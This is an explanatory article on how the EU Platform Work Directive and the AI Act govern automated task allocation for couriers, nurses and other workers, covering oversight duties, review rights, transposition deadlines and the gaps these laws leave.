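The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, applies to companies that use automated systems to organise work through an app or website. It can cover cleaning, care work and translation as well as food delivery and taxi rides. A hospital that schedules its own nurses generally falls outside it. Its best-known rule makes it easier for platform workers to claim employee status, but most of its rules on automated decisions also protect the self-employed.

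Platforms must tell workers what kinds of decisions their systems take or support, the main parameters those systems use, and the weight each parameter carries. A courier should receive a concise version of this information by the first working day, and again before any change that affects how the work is organised.

Article 10 requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee the effects of individual automated decisions. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do this, including the authority to override a decision, and platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. If they find a high risk of discrimination or decisions that infringed workers' rights, they must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing the system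 or no longer using it. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

Article 11 lets workers themselves object. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that such a system took or supported, and the platform has to name a contact person who can discuss it. For serious decisions, such as closing an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

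These rights come too late for most errors in task allocation. A courier who gets an impossible delivery time needs help within minutes, and the directive doesn't require an immediate answer or a right to refuse the job. A review can still restore lost pay or correct the system for the next courier.

The duty to correct a decision also applies only if the decision infringed the worker's rights. An assignment that sends a courier on a needlessly long route may be a clear error without infringing any right. The platform must correct an infringement within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which appears to mean the original decision. If so, that deadline can pass before the platform has to answer a request for review. A courier who requests a review on day ten is entitled to a reply by day 24, ten days after the correction was due.

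Other provisions make it easier to report problems. National law must protect workers from retaliation when they complain, and platforms must provide a private channel for workers to contact one another. Couriers who compare their assignments there may discover errors they could not see individually.

### Which countries met the deadline

Member states had to bring the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays reporting by EUobserver. Human Rights Watch had counted three in late November, before Lithuania joined them.

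444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds that around ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus had earlier laws that give platform workers employment status. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

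The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. A courier in Berlin therefore can't yet use Article 11 to demand a review from a platform. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a separate directive on whistleblowers.

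### When the AI Act covers task allocation

The AI Act applies to employers of every kind, but its strict rules cover only "high-risk" systems, which are listed in Annex III. Point 4, on employment, includes AI systems meant to allocate tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", to monitor and evaluate workers, or to make decisions affecting their terms of employment, promotion or dismissal.

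A system that gives the best delivery routes to couriers with high ratings therefore counts as high-risk. One that divides routes by distance alone might not count, unless it falls under another part of point 4. The Act has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work.

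Under this wording, rota software that considers only nurses' working hours and gaps in the schedule may fall outside the clause on task allocation. If the hospital connected it to the training register, the software would assign tasks according to each nurse's qualifications, which are arguably "personal characteristics", a term the Act does not define. A change that prevents a dangerous assignment could therefore bring the software under stricter rules.

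Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
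- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button.

Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at the workplace.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. The new date for Annex III systems, including those for task allocation, is 2 December 2027.

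Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a nurse in charge can understand it well and still approve the chemotherapy assignment. A warning that the software doesn't check qualifications would help her more. The Act provides some basis for such a warning, because it requires the developer's instructions to describe the system's limitations.

### What the rules secure and what employers decide

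Both laws address several of the steps between an error and its repair, but they secure some much better than others.

| What the person needs | Platform Work Directive | AI Act, for high-risk systems | What the employer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Main parameters and their weight, and explanations of individual decisions | Instructions that describe the system's limits, and output that people can interpret | Whether overseers can consult other records, such as a training register |
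| Training | Required for overseers and contact persons | Required for overseers | What the training covers, and whether anyone tests its effect |
| Authority | Power to override, with protection from dismissal | Ability and authority to override | Which decisions overseers look at, and whether workers may refuse a task |
| Time | "Sufficient" staff, and a reply to requests for review within two weeks | "Necessary support" | How many decisions each person handles, and how quickly |

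Authority is the best protected of the four, at least for the overseers whom the employer appoints. Neither law gives similar authority to the courier or nurse who receives the assignment.

Of the things overseers need, time is the least protected. If a platform made 100,000 assignments a day and employed five overseers for eight hours each, they would have about 1.4 seconds per assignment, so they could only look for patterns and investigate complaints. The directive permits this because it requires platforms to oversee the effects of individual decisions but doesn't require a person to approve each one. This oversight can keep a mistake from recurring, but it usually can't prevent the first occurrence.

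Neither law sets a minimum detection rate or requires employers to measure one. An employer could meet the requirements on training and authority even if its overseers miss most errors. The directive does produce some useful evidence, because platforms must answer requests for review in writing. If a platform upholds 200 objections in a month, it knows that its system made at least 200 errors that its staff had not corrected before workers objected. The true number may be much higher, because many workers never object.

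Workers' organisations mainly want governments to put these rights into force. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation told EUobserver that more and more workers face invasive algorithmic management, and that the delay denies millions of people their basic rights. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute considered the delay itself less serious, but warned that the Czech government might use the directive as a "Trojan horse" to weaken other labour protections.

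Lawyers at Littler, a firm that advises companies, warn in Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* that the definition of a platform is broad enough to include businesses that don't think of themselves as one, and that national versions of the directive may differ. They expect the stricter requirements for automated systems to be challenging in some countries. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) points to significant penalties. The maximum fine for breaching the rules on automated systems is the same as under EU data protection law: €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

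When a manager overrides a sound schedule, the company loses some of the savings it bought the software for, but if nobody overrides a bad schedule, much of the harm falls on the worker who has to carry it out, and sometimes on a patient or customer.

Little is known about how well such laws work in practice. Kim, Gao and colleagues (2025) say this about regulation of algorithmic management in general, and they studied workplace scheduling because it is one of the few areas where rules are already in use. Some US cities, for example, have Fair Workweek laws, which typically require employers to announce shifts in advance and pay workers extra for late changes. These laws give managers a reason to check a schedule before publishing it. They can also make late corrections more expensive, so a manager who discovers an error the day before a shift may be tempted to leave it.
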